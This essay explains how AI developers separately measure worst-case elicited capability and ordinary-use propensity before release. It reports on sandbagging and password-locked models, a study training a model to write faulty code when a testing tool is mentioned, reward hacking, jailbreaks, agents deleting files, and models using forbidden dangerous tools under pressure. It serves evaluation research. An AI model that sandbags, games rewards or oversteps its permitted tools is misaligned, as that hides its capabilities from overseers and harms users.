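# Worst-case capability and ordinary behaviour as separate inputs to AI release decisions

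## Two questions about a model before release

Before a company releases an AI model, it tests the model for danger and publishes many of the results in a document called a system card. Some tests measure the most a determined person could get the model to do, and mainly inform estimates of deliberate misuse. Others measure what the model does when ordinary people give it ordinary work, and mainly inform estimates of accidental harm.

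The difference is clear in a coding agent, which is a language model inside software that lets it read files, run commands and work through many steps without supervision. OpenAI released one, GPT-5.3-Codex, in February 2026. One question is whether a skilled attacker could get it to write a working exploit, meaning code that uses a flaw in somebody's software to break in. Another is whether it deletes files that nobody asked it to delete. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) covers both, with quite different tests.

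To test the model on exploits, OpenAI gave it a Linux machine with common hacking tools and set it professional-level "capture the flag" challenges, which require breaking into a program or server to retrieve a hidden string. Testers ran each challenge 16 times and scored whether at least one attempt in a set of 12 succeeded. On CVE-Bench, which uses real flaws in web applications, the model scored 90%. It passed OpenAI's thresholds on all three of the company's cybersecurity tests. As a precaution, OpenAI treated the model as High in cyber capability, a level at which the company's rules require extra safeguards, although it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level.

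Even a plain instruction such as "clean the folder" can lead an agent to run a command that wipes a directory. OpenAI had noticed that its Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across edits the user had made while the agent was working. It therefore trained the model with a simulated user who kept making conflicting edits, rewarded it for leaving those edits alone, and tested whether it preserved them, with no one playing the attacker. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.88, up from 0.76 for GPT-5.2-Codex. The two models were level on the capture-the-flag challenges and nearly so on CVE-Bench (90% against 87%). The newer model was noticeably safer to leave alone with a user's files, while its peak hacking skill had hardly changed.

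### What a release decision settles

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) divides the release decision into two questions: whether the model is safe to deploy at all, and which guardrails the deployment needs. It lists things a developer can adjust in response to test results: how many people use the model, which applications the terms prohibit, how long a chain of actions it may take by itself, which tools it can reach, whether customers may train it further, and how closely the provider monitors and filters its outputs. A developer can also release a smaller version, or start with a small release and widen it as evidence accumulates.

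A release decision also covers who gets access. In November 2026 OpenAI introduced a model for security work, which its *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes as an agent trained to find and validate exploitable vulnerabilities while staying within the scope researchers set. Abdullahi (2026), in *OpenAI Unveils GPT-6 Cyber*, reported that only authorised security researchers could use it. Skill at exploits was the model's selling point, so OpenAI addressed misuse by restricting who could use it. The agent's own conduct is a separate concern, since a capable hacking agent that goes outside the agreed network can do damage its user never wanted.

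The release choice with the longest-lasting consequences is between a hosted service and an open-weight release. In a hosted service, the model's parameters, which are the numbers set during training, stay on the developer's servers. The developer can log requests, block outputs, close accounts and withdraw the model. In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the parameters. Anyone can then run and retrain the model, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

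Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* treats testers as stand-ins for attackers. A team of 100 full-time contractors probably has more people and more skill than the lone terrorists who might try to misuse a hosted model, so if the team fails at a task, that is decent evidence that they would fail too. No team can stand in for the whole machine-learning research community, which will keep finding better ways to use a published model for years.

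### The two measures

Capability is what a model succeeds at when its behaviour is directed at the task. Testers bring it out through elicitation, which includes prompting, tools, repeated attempts and further training. Propensity is how often a model behaves in a given way across a stated range of situations.

Misuse is use by someone who wants to cause harm. Default use is use of the released model, with its normal settings and safeguards, by people who are not trying to make it cause harm. Accidental harm is harm the model causes that no user intended, whether because it misread an instruction or because training gave it a tendency nobody wanted.

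Both measures have a compact form. Let A be the set of methods open to an attacker, within some limit of time and money, and let S(a) be the model's score on a harmful task when somebody uses method a. Elicited capability is the highest of these scores:

C(A) = max S(a), over all methods a in A

Now let D be a distribution of situations in default use, so that D(s) is the share of situation s. Let h(s) be the probability that the model commits a given harmful act in that situation. Default propensity is the probability of the act when a situation comes up at random from D:

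P(D) = Σ D(s) × h(s), over all situations s

The weighting by likelihood follows a suggestion in *Thinking About Propensity Evaluations*, a work-in-progress essay from early 2024. The essay also recommends reporting how much the tendency varies between scenarios and, where it varies a lot, giving separate figures for separate conditions.

C(A), often called the "worst case", is the worst case only within A. In an invented example, a plain request yields a working exploit in 10% of attempts, a good scaffold (software that gives the model tools, memory and repeated steps) raises this to 35%, and retraining on exploit code raises it to 60%. If the developer hosts the model and offers no retraining, C(A) is 0.35. If the developer publishes the parameters, users can retrain the model and C(A) rises to 0.60, even though the developer has not changed the model. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025),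 in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, count the type of access, settings, auxiliary tools and token or query budget among the things that distinguish one evaluation from another. A capability score without these details is hard to interpret.

P(D) also changes with D. Suppose an agent destroys files the user wants to keep in 1 routine edit out of 100,000 and in 1 clean-up job out of 1,000. If clean-up jobs make up 2% of its work, the overall rate is about 3 in 100,000. If they make up 20%, the rate is about 21 in 100,000, seven times as high, even though the model is the same.

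Real results shift just as easily. *PropensityBench* (2025) tests what models would do if given dangerous tools. Under its standard tests, OpenAI's o3 chose wrongly 2.2% of the time and o4-mini 7.8%, but among models with such low rates, the figure rose to as much as 59.3% when the testers applied pressure. Those models are now old, but the size of the increase still matters because a tester has to decide whether to include pressured agents in D, and much ordinary work happens under pressure. Settings belong in D as well. *The Agentic Blast Radius* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that when users of a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, complained of deletions they hadn't requested, every reported case came from full-access mode with no sandbox.

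### Where the distinction comes from

The division took its standard form in May 2023, in a paper by Shevlane and colleagues. They asked to what extent a model is capable of causing extreme harm, and to what extent it has the propensity to do so. "Dangerous capability evaluations" would address the first question across nine areas, including cyber-offence, deception and weapons acquisition, and "alignment evaluations" would address the second. Their rule of thumb for combining the results was to treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming misuse or misalignment. A developer who wants to deploy such a model would then need very strong controls against misuse and very strong assurance that the model will behave as intended.

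They expected that showing a model behaves well would be harder than testing its capabilities. A capability test can succeed by finding one method that works, while showing good behaviour means covering a great variety of settings, including ones no tester thought of. A model's statement that it does not mind being shut down is also poor evidence of what it would do if it had a real chance to prevent the shutdown.

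The terms have changed since then. According to *Thinking About Propensity Evaluations*, researchers began using the term "alignment evaluations" in December 2021 and "propensity evaluations" in October 2023. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) prefers "propensity" as the more flexible and less loaded word. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) still keeps the two kinds of evaluation separate, with alignment tests and capability assessments in different chapters.

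Ordinary-use testing has to cover a wider range of harm than the alignment evaluations described by Shevlane and colleagues. They wrote about harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars, and deliberately left out models that merely perform important tasks badly. If an agent empties the wrong folder because it misunderstood a sentence, that is accidental harm as defined above, but it is outside the scope of their paper.

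### Capability as success if the model tries

The simplest definition of what a model can do, which is whatever it reliably does under some conditions, wrongly includes lucky or rigged successes. For example, if a model is told to reply "57" to every question and is then asked for the sum of 23 and 34, its reply will be correct but will be no evidence that it can add.

Philosophers have a better tool, the conditional analysis of ability, which goes back at least to G. E. Moore in the early twentieth century. On this analysis, a person can do something provided that she would do it if she tried. Similarly, a language model can do a task if there are some circumstances (a prompt, a set of tools, a way of sampling its output) in which it reliably succeeds whenever its output is best explained as directed at the task. "Trying" here doesn't imply an inner will, and a tester can check for it by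 altering the input. A model that is adding will give a different answer when 23 is changed to 24, but the same answer when the question is reworded. The rigged model fails this check because it replies 57 whatever the numbers are.

The account also helps explain safety training. Training a model to refuse mostly lowers how often it tries a harmful task, and barely changes how often it succeeds when it does try. This fits the fact that clever prompts can get around refusals and a little further training can undo them. A model behind a perfect filter still has the capability, just as a vase in bubble wrap is still breakable, but the combined system of model and filter lacks it.

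The account is harder to apply to a model trained so thoroughly that no prompt gets it to attempt the task. It may still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, yet it seems odd to insist that it still can. For a release decision, C(A) gives a practical answer relative to A. If no method available to users of the hosted service produces an attempt, elicited capability for that release is zero. If the developer publishes the parameters, A also includes retraining, which may well restore the capability.

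### Where the distinction blurs

Refusal is a behaviour, but it also distorts capability scores. Shevlane and colleagues listed resistance to malicious users among the things an alignment evaluation should look for, although its main use is against misuse. On one set of biology questions, OpenAI found that GPT-5.2-Thinking refused or gave a deliberately limited answer 30% of the time, against 0.1% for GPT-5.2-Codex, and attributed an apparent dip in GPT-5.2-Thinking's score to this. The company counts refusals as successes when deciding whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. Under the conditional account, they would instead be excluded, since the model was not trying. With 100 questions, 40 right, 30 wrong and 30 refused, the raw score is 40%, the score without refusals is 57%, and OpenAI's rule gives 70%. The last figure is too high unless the model could have answered every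 refused question correctly, but for a safety threshold it is better to overestimate capability than to underestimate it.

Capability can also distort measurements of propensity. If a model's knowledge grew while its tendency to be honest stayed constant, its truthfulness score would still rise. *Thinking About Propensity Evaluations* warns that people misread such trends as progress in character. Redwood Research concedes that skills and propensities are hard to separate precisely, and instead defines a capability evaluation by its purpose, which is to produce an upper bound on how badly a model can score on some measure of risk in a particular deployment.

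Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, tried to describe capability and propensity with one mathematical model. In the standard model of ability, the chance of success is σ(a(θ − b)), where θ is the ability, b the difficulty, a the steepness of the curve and σ an S-shaped function running from 0 to 1. More ability never lowers the chance of success, but a propensity can be too weak or too strong. They therefore multiply a rising curve by a falling one, which gives a range of good values between a lower and an upper limit. Their example is a choice between $10 for certain, $30 with a probability of 50%, and $500 with a probability of 1%. The $30 bet has the highest expected value, at $15. A reckless model chooses the $500 bet and a timid one takes the $10, even if both can calculate the expected values. Without the upper limit, the formula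 reduces to the one for ability, so capability is a special case of the same model. The team predicted performance better with both measures than with either alone.

P(D) is at most C(A) if A includes every situation in D and the testers score the same act in both, because an average cannot exceed a maximum. If no method can get a model to design a working pathogen, the model will not design one by accident. The bound is not useful for deleted files, because any agent that can run commands can empty a directory, so C(A) is close to 1 and P(D) may lie anywhere below it. Also, A usually leaves out some situations in D. For example, OpenAI's Codex models became more likely to destroy a user's work when someone edited a file while the agent was halfway through its own changes, and an attacker hunting for exploits has no reason to make such an edit.

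## How testers measure the most a model can be made to do

Testers can't try every method an attacker could use, so they look for a score as close to the maximum, C(A), as their time and money allow. Redwood Research divides the work into four steps. Testers first choose a risk metric, the quantity they ultimately care about, such as the number of backdoors a model inserts into a company's code each month. Next, they build a proxy task, which resembles the harmful task but is safe to run. They then raise the model's score on the proxy task as high as they can, and finally use that score to estimate how bad the risk metric could get.

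### Choosing an attacker and a task

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its hosted coding agent could help a small criminal group break into company networks. The answer depends heavily on the group. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* notes that malicious users differ in their skill with models, their knowledge of the subject and the computing power they can pay for. Testers can specify these details in advance, in this hypothetical case by assuming two competent programmers with $5,000 to spend and no means of retraining the model. The institute's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026) gives an average cost of about $10 for a hacking run with a limit of 50 million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. The group could therefore afford about 500 such runs.

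Testers next choose a proxy task. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), which describes practice among the large AI developers, distinguishes three kinds of test. In a relative assessment, testers compare the new model with an older one that the developer has already judged safe, and if the new model is weaker in every respect, testing can stop. In a bottleneck assessment, they measure a particular skill that experts believe is holding attackers back, such as laboratory technique in the case of biological weapons. In a threat simulation, they run a long stretch of the attack from end to end, sometimes with human novices playing the attackers.

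The UK's AI Security Institute tests how well models can break into a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes the attack as a chain of 32 steps, and the institute's *More compute, more capability* estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. Counting the steps shows testers how close a model gets to finishing, which a pass-or-fail score would not show.

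### Removing refusals and adding tools

Refusals distort capability scores, so the Frontier Model Forum advises testers to distinguish refusals from real inability. Developers commonly do this by testing a helpful-only model, a version trained or altered not to refuse. In effect, they assume that some attacker will get past the released model's refusals. Tests of the safeguards measure how hard that would be.

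A helpful-only model can still perform below its full ability. Redwood Research mentions two possible causes. The model may still be averse to dangerous tasks, or it may imitate people even at things people do badly, such as fooling a probe that reads the model's internal activity. Aversion tends to appear across many tasks, so a developer can probably train it away by including some dangerous tasks in the helpful-only training. If a model underperformed only on the few most sensitive tests, that training might not change the behaviour.

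Outside testers may have only the released model to work with. Guidance for them comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies in ten jurisdictions, including the UK, the US and the EU. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) asks evaluators to record whether safeguards were on or off, which jailbreaks (prompts that get round refusals) they tried and what effect these had.

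Testers then change how the model is run to improve its performance. The AI Security Institute lists prompts that break a task into parts, access to a command line or the internet, scaffolds that make the model revise its work, and setups in which several copies of a model criticise one another. These changes can improve performance as much as training with 5 to 20 times the compute.

Testers find a good setup by trial and error, so a prompt may look good only because it happened to suit the tasks they tried it on. The International Network therefore recommends splitting the tasks into separate sets: two to five tasks for experimenting by hand, 70–80% for tuning, and 20–30% that nobody looks at until the setup is final. It describes tuning on the tasks that produce the final score as one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. Splitting the tasks makes the final score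 less precise because it is based on fewer of them. If 25 of 100 tasks are held back for the final test, for example, a score of 40% has a margin of error of about 19 percentage points either way.

### Repeated attempts

An attacker who fails once can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

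because the attacker gets nothing only if all k attempts fail. With p = 0.05 and k = 50, this is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. On OpenAI's measure for its capture-the-flag challenges, which counts at least one success in 12 attempts, the same model would score 46%.

Real attempts are rarely independent, because a model that misunderstands the target once will probably do so again. Tasks also differ in difficulty, which an average conceals. Suppose the 5% is an average over two equally common kinds of task, one on which the model succeeds 10% of the time and one that it can never do. After 50 attempts at each task, it will have solved nearly all of the first kind and none of the second, so the true figure is about 50%. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) gives the correct calculation, which applies the formula to each task separately and averages the results.

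How much a model gains from more attempts depends on how many tasks are nearly impossible for it. On any one task, the chance that all k attempts fail falls exponentially as k grows. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) shows that when a benchmark has many tasks with success rates close to zero, the share of tasks left unsolved eventually shrinks only as a power of k. If that power is one half, making a hundred times as many attempts cuts the unsolved share by a factor of ten.

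Repeated attempts may also help little against a live target, because a failure can end the attack. A wrong password can lock an account, and a clumsy intrusion can alert staff who then fix the flaw. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and each failure ends the attack with probability d, the chance of ever succeeding is p / (p + (1 − p)d), even with unlimited attempts. With p = 0.05 and d = 0.2, that is 21%. An attacker who can get a copy of the target's software is much better off, because he can test attempts on the copy and use only one that works.

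An attacker who makes many attempts with a model has to recognise which one worked. He can check an exploit by running it, but a recipe for a pathogen comes with no such check. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) examined the value of feedback with six models and five benchmarks. In one condition the model was told whether each submission was correct, and in the other it was told only that its answer had been saved. Resubmitting raised scores on every benchmark. Feedback mattered most on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions, and on the programming tasks of SWE-Bench Pro.

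The team also compared a single long run with several shorter ones of the same total size. Separate runs helped most on self-contained questions and least on tasks where the model builds on its earlier work, such as a software project, presumably because each new run loses the progress made in the previous one. So 50 short attempts at a long network attack are a poor substitute for a few long ones.

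Irregular, a security company that ran the March 2026 tests with the UK institute, proposes measuring the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. At $10 a run and a 5% success rate, one success costs $200 on average, well within the invented group's budget. The cost per success is high when runs are too short to succeed, falls as runs get longer, and rises again once the extra tokens go into runs that have already gone wrong.

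### Retraining, and two kinds of bound

The last way to raise a score is to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on the task itself. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate correct demonstrations. In reinforcement learning, it makes its own attempts, and training makes it more likely to produce attempts like those that scored high.

Whether testers should fine-tune the model depends on what they want to bound. Redwood Research separates two aims. In "human-bounding" elicitation, testers stand in for human attackers to estimate what those attackers could get out of the model. In "generalization-bounding" elicitation, testers estimate how dangerous the model itself might become if some input in deployment unlocked behaviour that never appeared in testing. For this, they use a deliberately pessimistic version of the model in place of the real one.

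The hypothetical criminals cannot retrain a hosted model, so testers leave fine-tuning out when they estimate the most a human attacker could make it do. The developer may still fine-tune the model in case it was holding back during tests. Attackers can retrain an open-weight model, so the estimate for that kind of release includes fine-tuning. OpenAI retrained its open-weight model gpt-oss for dangerous tasks to see how far an attacker might get.

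Fine-tuning gives a trustworthy upper limit on what a model can do only if three conditions hold. A model that would underperform on the test tasks must also underperform on the training tasks, or the training has nothing to correct. Underperformance must lower the model's reward or raise its training error. The training must then remove the underperformance.

Redwood gives an example of how this approach can fail from the start. Ten dangerous tasks are split at random into five for training and five for testing. If the model holds back only on colluding with other AI systems, and that task is in the test half, the training doesn't address the holding back. If the halves are made more alike, the model may instead learn the dangerous skill during training. Redwood suspects that even GPT-2, a model from 2019, could learn to misbehave whenever the date 2024 appears in its prompt, which would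 reveal little about what it could do before training.

Testers still have to extrapolate from the proxy task to the real harm. A practice network without alert defenders makes an attack easier than it would be in reality, while testing the model alone can make it harder, because a human partner might get the model past the one step where it is stuck. Redwood suggests leaving a safety margin between the measured score and the level that would cause alarm.

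### Why the measured ceiling may be too low

Testers can miss a capability if they give a model too few tokens. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests with Irregular, models solved about 8% of the tasks only when the testers raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens per attempt. No model completed The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed limit cuts off the longest ones first. The institute found that raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the length of cyber task that the strongest models could complete 80% of the time from roughly 2 hours of skilled human work to 14 hours.

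Newer models also gain more from large budgets than older ones do, so giving every model the same small budget makes progress look slower than it is. The institute had estimated that this length doubled every 4.7 months at 2.5 million tokens. For models released over the past year, the trend is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens. The institute recommends plotting the score against the budget, because if the curve is still rising when testing stops, the last score is a lower bound on what the model can do. The curve showed no plateau on the institute's multi-step attacks, but on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, every model levelled off within its usual budget.

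A weak scaffold has a similar effect to a small budget. A model can take in only so much text at once, and on a long task it may lose track of what it has already tried. McFadyen and colleagues addressed this by having the model summarise earlier parts of the record. They kept their methods simple so that others could reproduce them, and they present the results as a lower bound on what more specialised work might bring out.

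Fine-tuning can fail to bring out a model's full capability because expert demonstrations are expensive and a handful may not be enough. The best strategy for a model may also be one that no person would demonstrate. Redwood Research notes that on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, AI agents checked their score about eight times as often as human participants did. Training such an agent to work like a person could make it perform worse.

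Some methods of drawing out a model's capabilities do not yet exist when it is tested. In 2025 Open Philanthropy, a foundation funding research on AI testing, listed as an open question which advances in prompting, tools or retraining should lead testers to retest a released model. A developer can repeat its tests as methods improve, but it can restrict the service in response only if it hosts the model.

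The most troubling possibility is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test. Redwood argues that if a model held back on only a few tasks, its results would look oddly uneven next to its other abilities and to earlier models, and that if it held back on many, ordinary training would probably remove the habit, because developers try hard to improve models at most tasks. The argument is weaker for unfamiliar skills, where nobody knows what score to expect. Redwood judged the models of its time incapable of such targeted deception, but models have improved a great deal since, so that judgement is a poor basis for a release decision today.

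### Experiments with hidden capabilities

Researchers can't check whether a method uncovers all the hidden capability in a real model, because they don't know how much is there. They therefore test methods by hiding a known capability and trying to recover it. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They then tried to restore full performance without the password.

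Supervised fine-tuning worked very well. On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because each answer carries so little information. Demonstrations from one area of mathematics also unlocked performance in the others. But when the demonstrations came from a weaker, error-prone model, performance often stayed far below the hidden level, no matter how many the team used. Reinforcement learning usually worked too, but it failed when the locked model was so poor at a task that it almost never produced a success to reward.

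That experiment used small models of the time, with locks that nobody had designed to resist removal. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) set a red team against a blue team. The red team prepared two sandbaggers and three harmless decoys, whose odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, were meant to mislead investigators. The blue team had 160 person-hours to find the sandbaggers by reading transcripts, varying prompts and inspecting the models' internal activity. It classified one of the five models correctly. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it classified two correctly.

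The training was worse than guessing at detecting sandbagging, but it did what an elicitation study needs. One correct demonstration of the test task restored the full performance of both sandbaggers. It also improved some of the decoys, so the blue team could not tell hidden skill from new skill. That confusion matters less when estimating a ceiling, because an attacker who can retrain the model gets the higher score either way. The content of the demonstration mattered, since training on other tasks did not remove the sandbagging, and neither did training against refusals.

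Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) set out in *Exploration Hacking* to exploit a weakness of reinforcement learning, which can strengthen only behaviour that the model tries. If a model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts and training compares 16 attempts at a time, more than 98% of the groups contain no success and so give training nothing to reinforce. A model that avoids good answers can therefore remain unchanged.

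Jang and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model, to write subtly faulty code whenever a task mentioned Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's software package for safety testing. The model's code passed about 65% of tests without that cue and about 20% with it. Reinforcement learning restored the model's performance when the team had trained the habit in lightly, but the score stayed flat when they had trained it in more thoroughly. In a second experiment, on hazardous biology questions, a model trained to underperform became less accurate during reinforcement learning, even though the training rewarded correct answers.

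Supervised fine-tuning broke both locks. The biology model went from 80% to 98% accuracy in 10 training steps, and the coding model recovered within about 100 steps. A smaller model wrote the coding demonstrations, and the bad solutions were filtered out, so testers may not always need an expert to write them. But the team treats fine-tuning as a basic check, since correct demonstrations may not exist for the tasks that matter most. The models also reasoned openly about underperforming, which made them fairly easy to catch.

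In *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (August 2026), Le, Tan and Williams-King recovered hidden skill without retraining. They recorded a model's internal activity while it answered honestly and while it sandbagged, found the direction in which the two differed, and set the activity along that direction to its honest value. On eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, this closed 94–101% of the gap between locked and honest accuracy on multiple-choice questions, as much as fine-tuning did. If a model scored 25% when locked and 85% when honest, for example, closing 95% of the gap would raise its score to 82%.

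This editing method needs some record of the model behaving honestly, which researchers can easily get from a model whose password they chose. Two to five pairs of examples were enough. If a model were really sandbagging, testers would first have to find a setting in which it performs at its best. The method also failed on "circuit-broken" models, in which further training scrambles the internal activity behind the hidden skill whenever it arises. Supervised fine-tuning remains the standard tool, and *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (November 2026) calls it a strong method and the most widely adopted one.

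The experiments give good reason to think that a few correct demonstrations of the right task will undo a simple lock. They provide much weaker evidence about tasks at which models outperform people, because testers may have no correct demonstrations to offer and must then rely on reinforcement learning, which a model can resist. All the locks were also artificial, and Taylor and colleagues caution that a model that sandbags because of its own goals might be harder to unlock than one trained to respond to a password.

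### What "we found no dangerous capability" supports

When testers get a model to do something dangerous, they have established that it can. When they fail, the most they have is evidence about the methods they tried. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, put this in mathematical form. They place dangers on a single scale of severity and take the testers' estimate to be the highest level that any test detects. The estimate can fall below the model's true level but never exceed it. If the true level has passed some threshold, the probability that every test misses this is

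exp(−R)

where R is the total sensitivity of the tests between the threshold and the true level. With R = 3 the testers miss the crossing 5% of the time, and with R = 1, 37%. If no test is sensitive in that range, R is zero and they are certain to miss it, however many easier tests they run. Nobody can measure R well in practice, as the three researchers acknowledge, but the formula makes plain that an evaluator needs tests at and above the level of concern.

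The number of attempts matters just as much. Suppose the coding agent has a 1% chance of breaking into the practice network on each independent run. Testers who make 50 runs will see no success about 60% of the time, and may well publish a score of zero. The criminals, with their 500 runs, would have a more than 99% chance of succeeding at least once if they could make that many attempts on the real network. Even 50 failures in a row are consistent, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a success rate of nearly 6% per run.

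A careful report of a negative result would state the model version, the tools, the number and length of the runs, any retraining, and whether the score was still rising when the runs ended. For the hosted agent, it might read: "In 50 runs of up to 50 million tokens each, a skilled team using a helpful-only version did not get through this network." This is useful evidence that a weaker attacker with a similar budget would also fail. It does not show what 500 runs would achieve, and it would give a developer very little information about the risk of publishing the model's parameters.

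## How testers measure what a model does in ordinary use

To estimate default propensity, P(D), testers need a set of situations that represents ordinary use and a way to judge what the model did in each. They can replay conversations that real people had with an earlier model, simulate users with software, have another AI system probe the model for bad behaviour, or build scenarios that push it towards a harmful choice. Only replayed conversations show how common each situation is.

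### Replaying real conversations

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI can forecast a ChatGPT model's behaviour before release. The team sampled turns at random from conversations with the model then in service, cut each conversation off after the user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. GPT-5 Thinking graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from sexual content to deceiving the user about tool use, and the share of bad replies was the forecast. After release, the team ran the same graders on real traffic to see how accurate the forecast was. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

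Developers most need to know whether some kind of misbehaviour is about to become more common. When a rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5 after release, the replay forecast got the direction right 84% of the time. The team compared replay with an older OpenAI test made up of "challenging prompts", real messages that had led previous models to misbehave. These prompts are useful for finding weaknesses, but they were a poor guide to changes in everyday behaviour. On the categories both methods covered, they were right 54% of the time, about the same as chance, compared with 92% for replay.

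The forecasts of the rates were rougher, generally within a factor of two to five of the real figure. Predicted and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but some kinds of misbehaviour are far more common than others, so a method can rank them well and still miss individual rates by a wide margin. For GPT-5.4, the method did no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as the previous model's, partly because many rates hardly changed. The biggest miss was on "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking (scoring well without doing the task as intended) that first appeared in GPT-5.1. The team predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real figure was 35.2.

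To trace such errors, the researchers also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4. These contained the messages users had actually sent to that model, so any remaining gap had to come from the simulated surroundings, such as tools that responded differently. The surroundings caused most of the largest errors. If they had been simulated perfectly, the largest forecast error would have been about 2.5-fold, even though the forecast relied on conversations with an older model. That is encouraging for chat, but agents spend much of their time using tools, and their surroundings are much harder to simulate.

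The sample also left out temporary chats, business accounts, software that calls the model directly, the coding product Codex, conversations with attached files, and users who had not let OpenAI use their data. The rates therefore don't cover how often a coding agent destroys somebody's files. Outside researchers have no access to such logs. The team also made forecasts from WildChat, a public collection of conversations, and these were weaker but still informative.

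Real traffic includes some people who are trying to cause harm, and default use excludes them by definition. *SCARCE* (2026) models the users of a deployed system as a harmless majority with a small hostile share, η. If the model breaks its safety policy at a rate r₁ for ordinary users and r₂ for hostile ones, the overall rate is

r = (1 − η) × r₁ + η × r₂

Suppose one message in 1,000 is hostile, 5% of hostile messages get a harmful response, and 1 in 100,000 other messages gets one by accident. The overall rate is about 6 in 100,000, and hostile users account for five of the six. A developer who mistook the overall rate for the accident rate would overstate the accident rate sixfold.

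### Simulated users and automated audits

A new product has no past conversations to replay, and some situations are too rare to turn up in a sample. In either case, testers have to invent the conversations, as OpenAI did with its simulated user for Codex. A simulation can repeat an awkward situation thousands of times and run for many turns, whereas the replay method stops after one reply. But a simulation leaves out any situation its designers didn't think of.

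Small details of an invented situation can also change the result a lot. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, took nine existing tests of model behaviour, generated new scenarios from descriptions of the original ones, and checked whether a model's behaviour on the new scenarios predicted its behaviour on the originals. The average correlation was 0.14, where 1 would mean that the new scenarios perfectly identified the same trouble spots. The behaviour of other models on the original scenarios was a much better predictor, at 0.53. The new scenarios predicted behaviour fairly well in one group, about misaligned agents, where the correlation was 0.56.

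Asking a model what it would do takes far fewer resources, but it worked even less well, with a correlation of 0.04. The models also gave lower rates of harmful behaviour for themselves than for "capable AI agents in general".

In an automated behavioural audit, an AI investigator runs the model through a large number of scenarios and looks for many kinds of misconduct. *Section 4a*, an outside summary of part of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), describes 2,300 sessions across about 1,150 scenarios, with real computer tools in a sealed environment. Most of the harmful behaviour found came after extensive elicitation.

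An audit tests a model in far more situations than a single benchmark does, but its designers choose scenarios likely to reveal misbehaviour. So if a model misbehaves in 2% of audit sessions, its rate in ordinary use could be a thousand times lower. Developers mostly use audits to compare a new model with its predecessors on the same scenarios. The poor record of challenging prompts is a reason for caution even in these comparisons, since a model can improve on hard cases without improving in daily use, or the other way round.

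### Scenarios that add pressure

The 979 scenarios in *PropensityBench* each give an agent a job and two tools for doing it, one safe and one dangerous. The scenarios cover cybersecurity, biology, chemistry, and an AI system's efforts to copy itself and gain resources. The instructions forbid the dangerous tool and describe the damage it would do. Every correct call to the safe tool returns an error, with a notice that the system behind the tool failed and the agent did nothing wrong.

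If the agent avoids using the dangerous tool, it receives up to 12 messages of rising urgency from increasingly senior people, and has up to 12 turns to act at each stage. The pressure takes one of six forms: a deadline, money, scarce resources, the prospect of more power, the threat of replacement, or lax oversight. Testers run each scenario with all six, for a total of 5,874 tasks. The model fails a task if it uses the dangerous tool even once.

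The team tested twelve models, all of them now old. On average, the models used the dangerous tool in 18.6% of tasks before any pressure and in 46.9% by the end. When the testers gave the tool a harmless-sounding name but left the warnings in place, the rate rose to 64.2%. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash had similar rates without pressure (3.6% and 3.7%), but reached 12.2% and 77.8% under pressure. o4-mini reached only 15.8% under pressure alone, but 59.3% when the tool also had a harmless name. When asked, the models said in over 99% of cases that they were not allowed to use the tool, so ignorance of the rules does not explain these results.

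None of these percentages is a rate in ordinary use. Each is the probability of a harmful act given that the agent has a dangerous tool, the safe one is broken, people keep pressing for results and nobody steps in. Even the figure without pressure assumes a broken safe tool. To turn it into a contribution to P(D), a tester has to multiply:

P(conditions and act) = P(conditions) × P(act, given the conditions)

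Under pressure, o3 chose the dangerous tool in 10.5% of tasks. At that rate, such pressure would add about 1 harmful act per 100,000 sessions if it arose in 1 session in 10,000, and about 100 if it arose in 1 session in 100. The benchmark has no data on how often it arises in ordinary use.

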